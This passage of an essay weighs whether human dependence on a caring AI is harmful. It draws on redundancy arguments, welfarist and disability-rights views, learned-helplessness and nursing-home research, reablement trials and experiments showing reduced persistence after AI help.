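An independent backup AI could act at once. Suppose the main AI and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in a million. But if one in ten of the main AI's failures also brings down the backup, the chance is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Shared causes of failure are common even when designers try to avoid them. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

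Two AIs might share training data, chips or a mistaken idea of what people want. Simple, single-purpose control software would share fewer of these weaknesses and could keep a power grid running at a basic level. People are slower than either, but they fail for different reasons. They are also the only backup that would still be useful if the public had lost all trust in machines. A country could sensibly keep all of these, using trained people for urgent tasks and archives for skills that there would be time to relearn.

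### Who should pay for the practice

Companies could pay for some of this because clients want to know that somebody can catch the AI's mistakes. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026), who works at a compliance firm, gives the example of a radiology group that promises to pay damages when its doctors miss one. Skilled doctors catch more mistakes, so the promise costs their group less, and a large promise is evidence of skill. But an insurer often covers part of the damages. If the insurer charges skilled and unskilled groups the same price, the insured part isn't evidence of skill. Bauer calculates that more insurance money doesn't help clients tell skilled groups from unskilled ones unless the insurer also inspects the groups' training and drills.

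This could work while AI makes regular mistakes that people can catch. A nearly perfect AI would lead to few insurance claims, so companies would earn little by staying skilled. And if the AI failed across a whole country, no insurer could pay for the damage. Since everyone would benefit from a working water supply, it seems fairer to fund a reserve of skilled people through taxes than to rely on whichever companies or hobbyists stay in practice.

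Paying volunteers well to keep up their skills may be easy, because a society with a caring AI would presumably be rich. But some of the risk would fall on other people. Grid operators can practise mostly on simulators, although Bainbridge noted that no simulator can include a fault nobody has thought of. Surgeons eventually have to operate on someone, and the patient takes an extra risk so that surgeons are ready for an emergency that may never come. A caring AI could ask for volunteer patients and limit them to operations where mistakes are easy to correct. It would also have to tell them that it could do the operation more safely itself, which might leave some surgeons without patients.

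## The view that dependence wrongs no one

Suppose an AI grows the food, treats the sick and does the paperwork. People are free to refuse any of this help, but most are glad of it, and they live long and happy lives without knowing how any of it works. Nobody has deceived them, forced them or taken their property, and they have lost only abilities they had stopped needing. People who hold this view think nobody here has a complaint, because the AI wrongs people no more than a supermarket wrongs customers who can't farm.

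### Everyone already depends on strangers

The best-known account of how much people already depend on each other is Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958). Read, who founded an American free-market institute, had a pencil tell its family history to show that no single person knew how to make one. Its wood was cedar from California and Oregon, its graphite came from Ceylon, and its eraser contained rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies. The loggers used saws made from steel that other people had produced, and drank coffee that others had grown. Most of these people gave no thought to pencils. Each exchanged a little know-how for other things, and American factories made about one and a half billion pencils a year.

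Specialization of this kind made people much richer. In 1776 Adam Smith reported that ten workers who divided up the steps of making pins could produce about 48,000 a day, and doubted that any of them could have made twenty alone. Specialization also gave people more choice about how to live, since someone who doesn't have to grow her own food can become a violinist. In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah extends the point to knowledge. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he relied on results he trusted but hadn't re-derived. If people can safely depend on millions of strangers, it seems odd to object when they depend on a machine that cares about them.

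Read's own essay contains the best reply. He was most astonished that pencils appeared without a "master mind" directing the work. If one graphite mine closed or doubled its prices, a factory could look for another. The miners also needed customers, just as Pullman needed his workers, which is why a strike could hurt him. A single caring AI that ran everything would be much like the master mind that Read was glad to do without. People couldn't switch to another supplier, and the AI would need nothing from them that they could threaten to withhold.

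Dependence on AI could also limit what humanity as a whole can do. Nobody can make a pencil alone, but people can make pencils together because someone knows how to do each step. After a complete handover to AI, there might be some steps that no human knows how to do.

This reply is a good objection to depending on one system, but it doesn't show that any particular person should learn to make pencils. Several AIs from rival makers, each able to take over from the others, would restore some of the choice that Read admired. People also accept some monopolies, such as the local water company, although they usually insist on regulating them.

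### Writing, calculators and the skills people gained

People have long worried that tools would weaken their minds. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king expects that people will instead stop exercising their memories and will seem to know a great deal while understanding little.

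Thamus was partly right, since writing made it unnecessary for bards to memorize whole epics. But he didn't foresee law books, reliable history or science, and Appiah points out that we know about his warning because Plato wrote it down. Hedoin's *AI and Individuality* quotes a writer who noticed the same pattern in their own use of AI. The writer could immediately describe the ability they might lose, but saw the benefit only afterwards, when it was obvious.

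Pocket calculators provide a better test, because researchers measured what happened to the children who used them. Supporters hoped calculators would free time for harder things. In a 1987 Los Angeles Times article, *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, the education professor David Pagni suggested that dropping some long division might free four weeks for logic, reasoning or statistics.

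*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), covering 133 studies. The table gives the average difference between pupils taught with and without calculators in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small benefit.

| What the tests measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
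| Calculation without a calculator | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation with a calculator | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Calculators therefore did little or no harm to ordinary arithmetic and helped somewhat with problem solving. The exception was among American fourth graders, who are about nine. Hembree and Dessart found that those who had used calculators did slightly worse without them than those who hadn't, with an effect size of 0.15. Hodgen and colleagues also describe an English project that taught children mental methods alongside calculators throughout primary school. These children became more fluent at arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less.

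This is good evidence that a tool needn't damage a skill that teachers still teach. It is much weaker evidence about dependence, because none of these schools stopped teaching arithmetic and left it to the machine. Too few studies tested the children again later to show whether they kept what they had learned.

The comparison with AI has another weakness. Pupils who spent less time on long division could move on to statistics because a calculator couldn't do statistics for them. A caring AI could do the statistics too, and whatever they turned to next. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes the beginnings of this in present systems. Earlier tools mostly led people to reorganise their mental work, whereas generative AI increasingly explains, weighs evidence and makes recommendations itself.

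People might still learn new things for pleasure, and they may not become less intelligent. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think the worry about losing particular skills is well grounded, but note that basic cognitive abilities seem very resistant to change. So the history of writing and calculators is reassuring about people's intelligence, but it is no reason to expect that a caring AI would leave people new skills to learn that anybody needed.

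### If only pleasure or desire counts

Defenders of dependence can reply that people can live well without being needed. Many are welfarists, who hold that all that matters morally is how well people's lives go for them. Some welfarists are hedonists, and others are desire theorists, who judge a person's life by whether they get what they want. On either theory, a skill has no value in itself. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham wrote that, prejudice aside, the children's game of push-pin was as valuable as music and poetry if it gave as much pleasure.

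A man who can't iron, and doesn't want to, may still always have pressed shirts because an AI takes care of them. Learning to iron would give him no extra pleasure and satisfy no desire, and it would take several dull afternoons. Comfort, however, does benefit him. The same AI might spare him back pain, worry about money and hours on hold to an insurance company, and leave him more time for his friends. A welfarist would say that taking this help away for the sake of his competence would make him worse off to serve somebody else's ideal.

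In *No, AI won't deskill students*, Cordasco reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of wellbeing. He defends the University of Chicago's June 2026 decision to give all its students an AI model. If AI is bad at a task, he argues, students who can't do the task themselves will hand in bad work and get poor marks, so they have a reason to learn. If AI is reliably good at it, they no longer need the skill and lose nothing by letting it go. He makes exceptions for some early learning and for the few people who must act in an emergency. He also accepts that people value skills for independence, for pleasure and as part of a tradition, but sets those reasons aside.

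Hurka and Bradford would answer that achievement is good for people whether or not they enjoy it or want it. Welfarists who think that only enjoyment, or only getting what one wants, is good for people deny this, and surveys about Nozick's experience machine don't settle the disagreement.

A more effective reply is that dependence can be bad even by the welfarist's own standard, because people often enjoy being good at their work and miss it afterwards. Appiah retells what the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff found when she visited American pulp mills that were switching to computer control in the 1980s. Operators who used to judge the pulp by touch now sat in air-conditioned rooms watching numbers. The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but one man told her it was like riding a powerful horse while someone behind him held the reins.

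A hedonist must count this unhappiness, though an AI could make up for it with other pleasures. Desire theories protect skill more firmly. If a woman wants to bake her own bread, no loaf from a machine will satisfy that desire, however good it is. But both theories protect only the skills that people enjoy or want. People may stop wanting what they can no longer do, which makes it harder to tell what their satisfaction shows.

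Hedonism may also imply that Williamson's humanoids did their inventor good by operating on his brain, since the operation left him contented. Few people accept that conclusion, and a desire theorist can object that the inventor didn't want the operation. But neither theory gives an AI any reason to teach the man who can't iron how to do it, and in a case like his the argument for comfort seems right.

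### Control over one's help

Disabled people have made a different argument, which doesn't depend on any theory of wellbeing. Ed Roberts was paralysed from the neck down by polio and slept in an iron lung. He began studying at Berkeley in 1962, and he and other disabled students helped start the independent living movement. They wanted to hire and direct their own assistants instead of living in institutions that decided when they got up. Ratzka (2003), in *What is Independent Living*, writes that independent living means having the same choices and control in everyday life that other people have, and that it "does not mean that we want to do everything by ourselves".

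Activists often compare two people with the same impairment. One dresses with an assistant in fifteen minutes and goes to work, while the other spends two hours dressing alone and is then too tired to leave the house. Doctors who measured independence by what people could do unaided would have rated the second person more independent, although the first has far more say over how the day goes. If independence means having that say, the nursing-home resident with stiff fingers loses nothing important when a carer buttons his shirt, provided he decides what he wears and when she comes.

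The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, adds that everyone depends on others as a baby and often again in illness and old age. A society that treats dependence as a failure therefore insults people for something that happens to nearly all of them. These arguments are convincing against the view that needing help is shameful in itself. They also count against judging AI's effect on people by how many tasks they can still do alone.

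However, control takes some understanding. Someone with a personal assistant can feel that a sleeve is twisted, explain how to fix it, and hire somebody else if the assistant won't listen. Most people couldn't tell in the same way whether an AI had chosen the right drug or set the right interest rate. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) describes a warning by Eric Horvitz and Robert West in *Science* that people may come to depend on technology they neither adequately understand nor effectively govern.

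Even a calculator can be hard to supervise. In *When calculators lie* (2019), LaCour, Cantú and Davis had students use an on-screen calculator that secretly gave wrong answers to two of six problems. In the first experiment it added 15%, so 1994 minus 1942 came to 60 instead of 52. Only 20 of the 94 students who used it for this subtraction checked their typing or corrected the answer. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did.

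In the second experiment, the calculator added 120%, which made the answer to the subtraction problem 114. More than a third of its users still showed no suspicion, although half of the students were given the problem as a question about a grandmother's age. In a third experiment, the chance of winning a gift card made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious. Students who understood more mathematics used the calculator as readily as the rest but were more likely to notice when it was wrong.

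Cordasco might answer that judging is a separate skill from producing. A good editor can tell what is wrong with a novel she could never have written, and he thinks students could learn to judge proofs without writing any, as long as somebody corrects them when they judge badly. This is plausible, and it means people needn't keep every skill to supervise an AI. But his students have teachers who know enough to correct them, and a society that had left a whole subject to AI might have no such teachers.

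In *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)*, a reply to Cordasco, Schliesser (2026) finds the same concern in the *Phaedrus*. Theuth invents writing, but Thamus decides whether to let it spread, because inventors tend to see only the benefits of what they have made. Schliesser thinks Thamus, as king, also worries that officials who govern through written reports may believe they understand a province when they have only read about it. A caring AI that both did the work and decided what people no longer needed to know would have the roles of both Theuth and Thamus.

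Patients already manage without understanding medicine because they can ask for a second opinion and rely on other doctors to discipline bad ones. To control the help they receive, people need enough general understanding to notice that something may be wrong, and some people or independent systems must be able to find out whether it is. The disability argument still holds despite this reply, but it now gives a caring AI a reason to protect people's ability to judge and direct their help.

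### Who would have to stay capable

A duty to keep people capable could also be unfair. Park and colleagues used a model to test the advice that people do a fifth of their tasks without AI. A healthy retired lawyer could meet that target by cooking and doing crosswords. A woman with arthritis, two small children and a sick father would meet it by doing laundry and filling in forms. The rule would burden her more than him, even though she needs the help more.

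Losing a skill can also open work to more people. Appiah describes a Boston bakery that the sociologist Richard Sennett studied. In the 1970s the bakers were Greek men who judged the bread by sight and smell, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. By the 1990s a computer controlled the baking, and men and women of many backgrounds ran it by tapping icons on a screen. Similarly, scientists who struggle with English can now use chatbots to draft routine paperwork. A rule that protected the old skills would have kept these people out.

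But the new bakery workers also earned less. Their employer could replace them easily because they had no craft skills to withhold. Help can also leave weaker users more exposed to mistakes. In LaCour's experiments, students who were worse at mathematics relied on the calculator just as much as other students but caught fewer of its errors. If people stopped learning, those who could afford tutors would probably keep some understanding, while the woman with arthritis would have to trust whatever the AI told her.

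The unfairness argument therefore defeats a rule that makes everyone do the same amount unaided, even without Mill's objection to forcing people to do things for their own good. It is much weaker against a duty that falls on the AI. A caring AI could do the woman's laundry and forms and look after her father for an afternoon. It could also offer to use the time to teach her something she wanted to know, and she could decline.

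Most of the view survives these replies. An AI that irons, files tax returns or does long division for people who are happy to be rid of the work seems to wrong no one. But people would have a complaint if the AI let their whole society lose the ability to judge its help or replace it, because the control that Ratzka demanded would then last only as long as the AI allowed it.

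## What research on caregiving shows about dependence

Carers give the most help to people who are already declining, so the fact that people who get more help can do less doesn't show that the help disabled them. Yet defenders of dependence mostly accept that help makes people less able, and ask why it matters. Psychologists have been trying since the 1960s to find out whether help causes decline or decline leads to help, first with animals and later in nursing homes.

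### Learned helplessness

In the 1960s Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. A day later they put each dog in a box with a barrier across the middle, where it could end a shock by jumping over the barrier. Dogs usually learn this within a few attempts, but many of these dogs ran about for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock ended by itself.

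In 1967, Seligman and Steven Maier tested whether the shocks had simply hurt the dogs too much. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the experiment, which used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second group was "yoked" to a partner in the first and received exactly the same shocks, which stopped when the partner pressed its panel. The third group received no shocks. The next day, dogs that had controlled their shocks jumped the barrier as readily as dogs that had received none, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped. In all, about two-thirds of some 150 dogs failed to learn to escape after inescapable shocks, compared with about 5% of dogs that had not received them.

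Maier and Seligman defined control with two probabilities. An animal controls an outcome if some act *A* makes the outcome *O* more or less likely, so that

P(*O* | *A*) ≠ P(*O* | not *A*).

For a yoked dog, the shock ended at the same moment whatever the dog did. The researchers argued that the dogs learned this, expected the same in the new box, and so stopped trying. Healthy people could show the same effect. In a 1974 experiment by Donald Hiroto, most students who had sat through loud noise they couldn't turn off later failed to escape a noise they could have stopped by moving one hand. In dogs, the effect was gone 48 hours after a single session of shocks but was still present a week after several sessions.

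In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of helplessness, proposing that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock and that animals learn when they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, which comes mainly from rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Long exposure to shock activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, and passivity follows without any learning. When a rat can stop the shock, it learns that it has control, and part of its prefrontal cortex then quiets those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats still turned the wheel but later behaved as passively as yoked rats, which had received the same shocks but could not stop them. When researchers switched it on in yoked rats, those rats later escaped well, though they had never had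 any control.

Learning control also protects rats from later stress. Rats that could stop shocks when they were 35 days old coped better with inescapable ones 56 days later, as adults. Most of this research used males. Females learned to turn the wheel that stopped the shocks just as well but gained no protection, apparently because they turned it by habit. When researchers blocked the brain's habit system, the females gained protection too.

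### Why too much care is a different condition

People whom an AI looks after too well might lack control in Maier and Seligman's sense, even though they aren't being hurt as the yoked dogs were. If an AI keeps a woman's glass full, she is equally likely to have water whether or not she gets up.

Maier and Seligman originally expected good things that arrive regardless of effort to have a similar effect to shocks. The best evidence came from pigeons. In 1973 researchers found that pigeons given free food were later slower to start pecking a lighted key, which signalled food, than pigeons that had earned their food by pressing a pedal. Critics replied that this kind of pecking is largely a reflex, and that the free-fed birds might have learned only to stand beside the feeder. A second experiment addressed some of these objections, and free food still slowed the birds' learning.

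The 2016 explanation makes it less likely that these pigeons were helpless. If long exposure to something unpleasant causes the passivity, free food shouldn't trigger it. The birds may have been slow because waiting by the feeder had always worked. Someone with a caring AI could become passive in the same way, by correctly expecting good things to arrive.

An AI that waits for requests differs even more from the shock experiments. The woman gets water only when she asks, so she learns that she has control. She could become dependent, since she may never learn where the tap is, but that is nearly the opposite of believing that nothing she does matters. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* (2026) treats dependence and helplessness as steps in one process, in which students who depend on AI stop seeing any link between effort and results and then become helpless. According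 to *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity* (2026), there is little direct evidence linking AI dependence to helplessness.

The newer research raises a different worry about too much care. Activating the protective part of a rat's brain gave lasting protection only if the rat was also receiving shocks. Baratta and colleagues therefore suggest that a person who experiences only positive events may be unable to build up resistance to bad ones. That is a large extrapolation from experiments on rats. If it is right, an AI that tried to remove every difficulty from people's lives would leave them badly prepared for any it missed.

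### Who does what during morning care

Margret Baltes, a psychologist of ageing, and her colleagues sent observers into nursing homes to record, in order, what residents and staff did during washing, dressing and feeding. If a resident washed her own face, the observers counted it as independent behaviour, and if she asked for help or waited for it, as dependent behaviour. They counted an aide as supporting independence if the aide encouraged the resident to wash herself, and as supporting dependence if the aide did it for her.

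Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, watched 17 staff and 36 residents over 23 days. They recorded 1,428 acts with staff present, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. Residents mostly did things for themselves, but the most common staff behavior was supporting dependence. Staff usually helped when a resident acted dependently, and even when she had just done something independently, they were more likely to take over than to encourage her.

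Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980), in *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, followed 6 staff and the 48 people they cared for on one ward, for an hour each morning over 11 days. Staff most often ignored independent acts rather than interfering with them, but they almost always responded to dependent acts with help.

To check whether the pattern lasted, Baltes and her colleagues observed 40 residents for 14 days at a time on three occasions, three months apart (*On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, 1983). Other people reliably responded to dependent self-care with support, but had no reliable response to independent self-care. The pattern was similar for men and women, for new and long-standing residents, and for people in better and worse health. If staff had only been matching their help to each person's needs, health should have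 made more difference.

Baltes called this pattern, in which carers attend to dependent behaviour and ignore independent behaviour, the *dependency-support script*. In 1992, she and Hans-Werner Wahl looked for it by observing 22 older people who received care at home. Dependent behaviour again brought help, although independent behaviour got a more mixed response than in nursing homes. The routines of large institutions therefore can't be the script's only cause.

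More recently, Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) reported a similar pattern in *The support of autonomy for nursing home residents with dementia*. They made 1,815 observations of morning care for 55 people in Dutch nursing homes and found that staff took over tasks regardless of what each resident could manage. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) treats Baltes and Wahl's work as strong evidence that carers can create a need for help where none existed. Residents also influence their carers. For *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nursing assistants in the Chinese province of Hunan, who described how residents' own wishes and expectations affected whether they took part in their care.

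Observing the order of events can't show that the help caused the dependence. An aide may take the washcloth from a resident because she has seen that resident struggle with it every day for a month. Baltes, Eva-Maria Neumann and Sigrun Zank tested the cause more directly in 1994, with a programme that trained staff in three institutions to notice and encourage independent behaviour. The trained staff did this more often, and their residents began doing more for themselves. Since the residents' illnesses hadn't changed, at least some of their earlier dependence must have come from how staff treated them.

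Reassuringly, the observed residents went on washing and dressing themselves more often than not, even though staff seldom rewarded them for it. Barton and colleagues suggest that people may have their own reasons for doing this. Pride and habit are likely ones. An unhelpful pattern of care can evidently go on for months without making people stop trying.

### Dependence can win company

Residents in these homes could get company by needing help. Those who dressed themselves usually did so alone and in silence, but an aide would spend several minutes touching and talking to a resident who held out his arms for help. Seeking help was a reasonable choice for a resident if nobody else was going to talk to him before lunch.

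*The many faces of dependency in old age* (Baltes, 1996) distinguishes this "learned dependency" from learned helplessness. A helpless person has learned that nothing he does makes a difference, while the man with his arms out has learned that holding them out works. The book also describes people who accept help with some tasks to save their strength for others, much as disability activists defend having an assistant help them dress so they can keep their energy for work. Both kinds of dependence are partly a way for people to get what they want.

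*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (2023) found that residents who felt autonomous had better physical and psychological wellbeing and relied on staff more willingly. This supports the view that dependence needn't wrong anyone. Residents who rely on staff aren't necessarily passive or controlled by them.

Still, the man who holds out his arms to be dressed may eventually lose the ability to dress himself, when all he wanted was for someone to talk to him. A good carer would let him do up his own buttons and talk to him while he did it.

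An AI could do this easily, because it wouldn't have eight other people to dress. But even a helper with plenty of time can follow the dependency-support script. Suppose an AI assistant speaks only when someone asks for help. A lonely widower would get a friendly conversation if he asked it to arrange a boiler repair, but he would hear nothing from it if he repaired the boiler himself. To avoid rewarding dependence, a caring AI would have to take as much interest in what people do without it as in what they ask it to do.

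### Puzzles, plants and visitors

In 1982 the physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer tested whether even a few sessions of help can make people less capable. Nursing-home residents tried a simple jigsaw puzzle and then had several practice sessions, in which an examiner helped some of them place the pieces and only encouraged others. When the residents later worked alone, those who had been helped did worse than they had at the start, and those who had been encouraged did better.

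Less practice could explain why the helped residents didn't improve, but it doesn't easily explain why they got worse. They may have taken the help as a sign that they weren't capable. The result resembles Julia Leonard's finding that young children give up sooner after an adult takes over. Some training for carers now distinguishes between prompting someone to do a task and doing it for them. In *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, Hanniffy and Kelly (2025) taught three dementia care workers to begin with the smallest possible prompt and add more help only if the patient needed it.

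Langer is better known for an experiment with houseplants in a Connecticut nursing home, which she and Judith Rodin reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, and gave them choices to make and a plant to look after. Residents on the second floor heard the administrator stress that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, ratings showed that 93% of the first group had improved overall, while 71% of the second had become more debilitated.

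Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months. They reported in 1977 that 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group. Many textbooks repeated this striking result, but the statistics were wrong. A year later the two researchers published a correction, which Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes. It changed the test score for the difference in deaths from *z* = 3.14 to *z* = 1.73. If the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the first score about once in 600 studies, and one as large as the second about once in 12. Researchers usually want a score of at least 1.96, or about once in 20. They conceded that the result needed "a more cautious interpretation", a passage also quoted in McKnight's' *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*

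A study of 91 people could easily miss a real effect on deaths, so Hall goes too far in concluding that the treatment had none. But he identifies a worse problem with the design, which is that the researchers assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so everyone in one group shared the same nurses, neighbours and windows. If the fourth floor had kinder staff, that alone could explain the results. The 1976 findings also rest on only 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51%, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*.

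Even if the effect was real, it is hard to know what caused it, because the fourth-floor residents received a talk, some choices and a plant all at once. Watering a plant takes very little skill, so the experiment is better evidence about letting people make decisions than about keeping them competent.

In a related experiment published in 1976, Richard Schulz divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups and had college students visit three of the groups over about two months. The first group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. The second had no choice but knew in advance when the student was coming, the third received visits at random, and the fourth received none. The first two groups were healthier and happier than the others by the end. They did about equally well, so knowing when to expect a visitor seems to have mattered more than controlling the visits.

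After the students stopped visiting, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study and published the results in 1978. The people who had benefited most had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while those who had received random visits or none had stayed about the same. With only ten people in each group, a few illnesses could have produced much of this difference. The finding is still worrying, because the visits were pleasant, well meant and seemingly harmless, yet the people who gained from them may have ended up worse off than if no student had come.

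Schulz and Hanusa thought the residents on Langer and Rodin's fourth floor might have kept their gains because they had learned to see themselves as responsible people, and nobody took that away afterwards. Schulz's residents had come to enjoy something only the visitors could provide. Two small studies can't establish this explanation, but they suggest that it matters whether the benefits of help would last after the helper leaves, and that a carer who plans to step back should consider how stopping will affect people.

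### Training people to manage at home

*Reablement* tries to reverse dependence. Ordinary home carers might come every morning to shower a woman who has broken her hip. A reablement team visits for a limited time, asks what she wants to be able to do again, and helps her practise it in steps. The team may also fit a rail or bring a shower stool. In *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden*, Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues (2025) describe the goal as keeping or restoring the abilities that let older people live in their own homes.

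In one of the largest trials, Gill Lewin and colleagues randomly assigned 750 older Australians to reablement or ordinary home care. Over the next two years, people in the reablement group used an average of 117 hours of home care, 39% fewer than the 191 hours in the other group. But hours of care are an imperfect measure of ability, because staff who value independence may offer less help to people who could still benefit from it.

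Trials that measure ability directly have found less evidence of benefit. A 2016 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found only two suitable trials, including Lewin's, with 811 people in total. Reablement improved people's ability to manage daily tasks by about 0.3 standard deviations after nine to twelve months, a small to moderate benefit. That figure came from 249 people, and the reviewers rated the evidence very low in quality. In a Dutch trial published in 2021, Teuni Rooijackers and colleagues trained home-care teams in reablement and followed 264 of their clients. These clients sat for as long each day as clients of untrained teams and were no better at daily tasks.

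Results from care homes are also mixed. Ngaire Kerse and colleagues ran a trial in 41 New Zealand homes, published in 2008. A nurse helped 330 residents set goals and build exercise into everyday activities, while 352 others received social visits. The programme had no overall effect on how well people functioned. It may have helped residents without cognitive impairment, but those with impairment became more likely to be depressed. Encouraging people to do more can hurt someone who keeps failing.

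Research continues because the problem persists. *Reablement in Residential Aged Care (Re-RAC)* (2025), the plan for a Swedish trial, cites studies finding that care homes often have a "passivating effect" on residents. *Positive changes after a reablement program for older people in the Netherlands* (Branderhorst-Pruijssers, Metzelthin and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results, but it describes a feasibility study, which mainly tests whether a programme is practical. In Australia, *Implementing reablement for community dwelling people with dementia* (2025) reports better physical functioning in one client.

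There are two possible explanations for the small benefits of reablement. Illness and age may cause most dependence in old people, in which case better care could not have prevented much of it. Or care may cause a good deal of it, but a few weeks of practice may not be enough to undo years of being helped. If the second explanation is right, a caring AI would do better to keep people in practice than to plan on retraining them later.

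### From nursing homes to healthy adults

Old people lose physical abilities unusually easily. In a 2007 study by Patrick Kortebein and colleagues, 12 healthy older volunteers spent ten days in bed and lost nearly a kilogram of muscle from their legs. An 85-year-old man who stops climbing stairs may never manage them again, while a 40-year-old who stops cooking can probably pick it up again in a few weeks. We can therefore infer little about most of the people an AI would look after from how fast nursing home residents decline or how hard that decline is to reverse. But the evidence would apply directly to all of those people once they grew old.

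Nursing-home residents also have few other things to do. If an aide takes over dressing, the resident may lose the main physical task of his day, whereas a busy mother who hands over her tax return spends the evening on something else. The mother also chose her help and can refuse it later, while residents often get help they never asked for from people they can't easily send away. The nursing-home studies mostly concern taking over tasks, and taking over a task that someone has already started may discourage them in a way that accepting a task they have handed over does not.

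The effects of attention and encouragement are more likely to carry over to AI users, since they don't depend on physical frailty. Helping made old people worse at a jigsaw and made four-year-olds give up sooner, so it probably has similar effects on adults between those ages. Experiments with AI users test this directly. The nursing-home research also shows that carers can encourage dependence without intending to or noticing it.

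The carers in these studies could still do whatever the residents had stopped doing, so the research can't show what happens when a whole society loses a skill.

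## Whether help from AI weakens people's own abilities

Researchers can test the effects of AI help more directly than the effects of nursing-home care, because they can randomly choose who gets the help and then take it away. The important result is how well people do afterwards without the AI, compared with similar people who never had it. Their work with the AI is weak evidence of this, since a student with a chatbot may hand in an excellent essay and be unable to write the next one alone.

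Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes *K*₀ for a person's unaided ability beforehand and *K*₁ for their unaided ability after a period of AI use, so the change is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀.

AI can hold back people's learning even when their scores improve. Suppose a student scores 50 on a test, studies with AI for a month and then scores 60 without it. If similar students who studied without AI went from 50 to 70, using AI lowered her second score by 10 points.

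AI could leave people less able by causing them to lose skills they already have, by letting them finish work without learning how to do it, or by making them give up sooner. A single test score can fail to distinguish these effects, because a person who skips a problem gets the same zero as a person who can't solve it.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. Brian Christian, one of the researchers, argues that true care leaves people able to manage without it.

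In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some of them could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help with the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the correct answer immediately. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

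Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, while those who never had it solved 74%. But before comparing the groups, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions. People with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The fractions check and another for inattention removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 people with it. So the people left in the group without AI were probably better at fractions from the start.

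Liu and colleagues acknowledge this issue, and it could be large enough to explain the whole result. If everyone they removed had stayed and solved none of the last three problems, the AI group would have scored about 55% and the other group about 54%.

The second experiment fixed this. Its 667 participants took a short test before the AI was available, and the researchers removed those who failed every question, about one in eight from each group. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked solutions and later took it away, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage that fast.

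| Experiment | People compared | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is the most trustworthy of the three, and its gap in problems solved is about a third as large as the first one's. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 50 experiments. Chance would produce the difference in skipping about one time in four. So there is good evidence that people solved fewer problems after losing the AI, and weaker evidence that they gave up more often.

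The harm seems to have fallen mostly on people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it this way, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been weaker or less motivated to begin with. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, while people who were never given it solved 77%. Access to an AI they didn't use can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated already, although the short test at the start hadn't shown it.

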